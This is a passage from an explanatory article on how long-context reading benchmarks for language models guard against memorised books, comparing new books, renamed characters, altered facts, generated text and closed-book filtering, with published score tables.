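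Copyright prevents the group from publishing the 63 new books. The group also withholds its claims about those books so that developers cannot train on the answers. It releases only the data on the classics, which models are most likely to have memorised, so outsiders cannot inspect the data on the new books that makes the benchmark useful. In testing, the two Gemini models did not judge about 48% of the claims, apparently because Google's software blocked copyrighted text, and only 354 pairs had answers from all six leading models.

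New books also soon become old enough to appear in training data. Motif 3's training cutoff, for example, is later than every book in NoCha, so its training data could include them all, along with reviews and plot summaries. The group has promised to keep adding books and testing new models, but a new model's score on this year's books is not directly comparable with an older model's score on last year's, because the new claims may be harder. The group would have to run the older model again on the new set, if its developer still offered it.

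Even a book published after the cutoff may be partly familiar to a model. Colm Tóibín's *Long Island* (2024) continues the story of his earlier novel *Brooklyn*, which a model may know well. The group reduced this problem by telling writers to use only claims that depend on the book in the benchmark. General knowledge may also help. The six leading models scored 56.4% on historical fiction but 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction, where the rules of the world come from the book itself. But the speculative books were also longer, and their claims may have been harder.

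#### Short new texts

A tester can get new text much more cheaply by collecting it automatically. For *LatestEval*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) gathered recent research papers, BBC news articles and guides to software projects, then used GPT-4 and simple templates to write questions. In one week of July 2023 they found 3,626 suitable texts. They also replaced the sentences containing the answers with placeholders, so a model would have to infer an answer from the remaining text.

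None of these texts is longer than 1,800 words, or about 2,450 tokens. Filling a 128,000-token context would take at least 52 of them, so the context would again contain joins between unrelated passages. There would be far fewer than the 500 or so in a haystack of 250-token snippets. Public records such as the court opinions that Srikumar and colleagues used are another source of new text.

### Changed names

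Changing the names in an old novel is cheaper than paying people to write about a new one. *∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a set of long-context tests averaging about 200,000 tokens, used this method. People replaced the most prominent names in each novel, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones, and made the same changes in the questions and answers. The paper calls the altered books "fake novels".

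When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, it identified both the original books and the changed names. This fits the earlier evidence that models can identify a book from a fragment even without a character's name. The choice of novels may have made this easier, since the websites Zhang and colleagues list as sources, SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, publish study guides to widely taught books.

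If a model recognises a novel despite the new names, it could still answer most questions from memory. For example, one sample question in ∞Bench asks what colour dress character A wore when she met character B for the second time. A model that works out who A and B are can recall the colour, because only the names have changed. If the answer is a name, the model would also have to match the original character with the new name, which it could do from the text.

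Changing names can even make the effect of memory harder to detect. Without the text, a model asked about an invented name can't easily tell which novel the question is about, so its closed-book score would probably be low. With the text, the same model could recognise the novel and use what it remembers. A low closed-book score on a renamed novel is therefore poor evidence that memory plays no part in the score with the text.

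One clear use of changed names is to identify errors caused by memory, and this would also work with filler. A tester could rename every character in a haystack, ask about an invented needle, and count the answers that contain an old name.

#### Checking the altered text

Replacing words by hand takes care, because a change in one sentence can contradict another sentence. For *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) had people choose words and phrases to replace, apply the changes throughout the text and reread it for conflicts. If they found any, they revised the replacements and checked again. One set of 101 English questions needed 476 replacement rules, nearly five per question.

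LV-Eval also contains a needle test that uses books from PG19 as filler, with haystacks of up to 256,000 words. The test has one question and only three replacement rules. These rules can keep a model from answering the question from general knowledge, but they leave the books almost as familiar to it as before.

In *XL²Bench*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) made three altered versions of the test novels. For the first, a language model replaced names, places and times. For the second, it translated the text between Chinese and English. For the third, they inserted an unrelated short story as an extra chapter and added questions about it. They then compared the scores of one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B, on the original and altered versions of the Chinese set.

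Most scores fell. The researchers scored question answering by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, and the model's score dropped from 9.8 on the originals to 6.5 with replaced details, 5.1 in translation and 3.4 with the inserted story. Ni and colleagues conclude that the changes reduced the effect of contamination. But clumsy translations or inconsistent replacements would also lower scores, and the study didn't test the same changes on unseen novels for comparison. Scores on role-played conversation rose slightly in all three versions, which removing memory does not explain. Translation also may not hide a book very well, since GPT-4o could identify most of the novels in *OWL* from machine-translated passages.

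### Changed facts

A more direct method is to change the text so that the remembered answer is wrong. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this with four existing sets of questions about supplied documents. It did not use novels, but the method could apply to questions about a book.

First, they looked for questions that a model might be answering from memory. They tested each question in three ways and flagged it if the model answered correctly without the documents, failed on a reworded version with the documents, or still gave the old answer to a version that contradicted the original.

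Next, the researchers located the passages that supported the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, answered the question, and they used its reasoning to search the documents for the most relevant passages. They then checked that the model could answer from those passages alone, and searched again if it could not.

Finally, a language model wrote several versions of the passages that contradicted the original facts. In the paper's illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". To choose among the versions, the researchers calculated

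PPL(q) − PPL(q | C)

where PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question by itself and PPL(q | C) is its perplexity after the rewritten passage C. They kept the version with the largest difference and interpreted it as the strongest contradiction of the model's knowledge. However, the formula measures how much the passage helps a model to predict the question. A passage can do that just by being closely related to the question, whether or not it contradicts anything.

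#### How far the scores fell

Scores fell most on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Fang and colleagues revised 71% of its entries. For comparison, they also tried a simpler method, in which a language model chose a random new answer and rewrote the evidence to match. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. It leaves out Phi-4 because the paper gives two different original scores for it.

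| Model | Without documents | Original documents | Estimated reading rate | Random new answer | Contradictory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 71% | 52% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 64% | 51% | 47% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 64% | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 65% | 52% | 50% | 43% |
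| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 60% | 46% | 41% | 41% |

The middle column, which is not from the paper, applies the earlier formula for the reading rate to the first two columns of scores. For GPT-4o, that gives (0.69 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 47%.

The scores with random new answers average about 2 points below these estimates, so two quite different methods give similar figures for how well the models read when they cannot answer from memory. The agreement is rough, because the researchers left some entries unchanged and a rewritten passage may be easier or harder to understand than the original.

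The contradictory versions average about 7 points below the estimates. Fang and colleagues regard the lower scores as a sign that this method resists memorisation better, but they could also mean that it overcorrects. Changing a fact removes the benefit of remembering it, but may also put a model at a disadvantage if it relies on its memory over the text, as some models did when Banerjee and colleagues told them that falafel contained minced lamb. Such a model would score lower than one that read equally well and had never learned the original fact. The test then measures whether a model uses the text over its memory, as well as whether it can find the answer in the text.

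The results on another of the four sets, MuSiQue, are less consistent. GPT-4o fell from 51% to 39%, but Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23% to 33%. Removing memory cannot raise a score unless the memory was misleading, so the rewriting probably made some questions easier.

#### Applying this to a novel

Changing a fact in a novel can be much harder than changing one in a set of encyclopedia articles. If a tester changed the ending of *Pride and Prejudice* so that Elizabeth Bennet married someone else, they would have to rewrite a large part of the book to prepare for it. Otherwise the earlier chapters would contradict the ending, and a careful reader could defend either answer. Passing details are easier to change. For example, a tester could change the number of candles at the bishop's dinner in *Les Misérables* by editing a few sentences, provided no later chapter mentions them.

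This method is of no use for filler, because an invented needle leaves no remembered answer to make wrong.

### Generated text

A test maker can also avoid real books entirely, as Banerjee and colleagues did by building their test from generated facts about invented companies and people. A model cannot have memorised these facts from a novel, and if they end up in training data after publication, a program can easily generate new ones.

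The main drawback of testing with a list of separate facts is that no fact depends on another. In a novel, a pronoun may refer to someone in the previous paragraph, and an event in chapter 20 may change the meaning of one in chapter 3. With a list, a tester can ask what a company makes but not why a character changed her mind.

Some of the tests in ∞Bench go further and use no prose. In one, the model gets a long list of paired random identifiers and has to find the partner of a given one. GPT-4 scored 89% on this test and 67% on multiple-choice questions about the renamed novels, where guessing would earn about 25%. Zhang and colleagues say their synthetic tasks have no direct use in the real world, and include them to test particular abilities.

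Karpinska and colleagues compared NoCha with RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes several kinds of needle test. The RULER scores are for inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | RULER | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% |

A high RULER score did not mean that a model could judge claims about a novel. But the five models ranked in the same order on both tests, so the synthetic one was still somewhat useful for ranking them. The gap in scores reflects differences in difficulty as well as realism. In a sample of 121 NoCha pairs, nearly half required evidence from across the book, which is harder than finding a needle. Even on the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, the six leading models averaged only 59.8%.

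Generated filler may also favour models related to the one that wrote it, since a model would probably find a related model's text easy to predict. The text would then have the low surprisal of a familiar book, even though it was new. Karpinska and colleagues give a similar warning about questions, which may be easier for models from the same family as the one that wrote them. A tester could reduce this risk by using several unrelated models to write the filler.

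A language model could also write an entire novel, which would restore the story and the links between chapters. Someone would have to check it for contradictions, and the plot might borrow heavily from well-known books.

### Removing questions that a model can answer without the book

The method that takes the least compute leaves the book unchanged. The tester asks every question without the text and drops those that the model answers correctly. These prompts are short because they omit the book. A NoCha claim averages 23 tokens, whereas the book that accompanies it in the ordinary test averages 127,000.

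One attempt per question is too few, as the second run in *SagaScale* showed, but repeated attempts create a problem for multiple-choice tests. If a model picks blindly among four options, its chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts is

1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

A tester who dropped every question the model answered correctly at least once in four attempts would lose about two-thirds of the questions because of lucky guesses. It is better to remove the answer options during this check, or to drop a question only if the model answers it correctly much more often than chance.

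Instead of dropping questions, the tester can give them different weights. If the model answers question i correctly without the text in a share pᵢ of attempts, the question gets a weight of 1 − pᵢ. With aᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer with the text and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

score = Σ(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a test has ten open questions. Without the book, a model always answers four of them correctly, answers two correctly half the time and never answers the other four correctly. With the book, it gets the first six right and two of the last four. Its ordinary score is 80%. The weighted score is (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4), or 60%. If the tester dropped the six questions that the model had ever answered correctly without the book, the score would be two out of four, or 50%.

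Both methods make it harder to compare models. If the questions are weighted differently for each model, the models are in effect taking different tests, and the one that knows more about the books is scored mostly on obscure details. *SagaScale* avoided this by using one filtered set of questions for every model. However, a later model may answer some of the remaining questions from memory, so the tester has to repeat the check and may have fewer questions left each time.

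The check also misses answers that a model recalls only when the text reminds it of the book, and changed names make such misses more likely.

Closed-book filtering does nothing for filler, because every question about an invented needle passes, however well the model knows the haystack.

### How the methods compare

Several of these methods work well together. For example, a tester could use pair scoring and closed-book filtering with new books. The table compares each method, used alone, with snippet concatenation.

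| Method | When the book is filler | When the questions are about the book | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet concatenation | Removes the order of events but leaves names and much of the wording | Unsuitable if answers depend on the order of events | Very little | May make needles easier or harder to find |
| New books | Removes memory of the text | Removes memory of the text and plot | Paying readers to write questions | Copyright limits publication, and later models may have seen the books |
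| Changed names | Leaves most of the text familiar but can reveal answers from memory | Makes it harder to recall names, but not events or details | Checking the altered text for contradictions | Models can recognise the book |
| Changed facts | No benefit | Makes remembered answers wrong | Rewriting every passage that mentions the fact | May penalise a model for knowing the original |
| Generated text | Removes memory of real books | Removes memory, but needs a coherent invented story | Little for separate facts, more for a long story | Less like the documents people actually use |
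| Closed-book filtering | No benefit | Removes questions that a model can answer unaided | Little | Misses memories that the text itself triggers |
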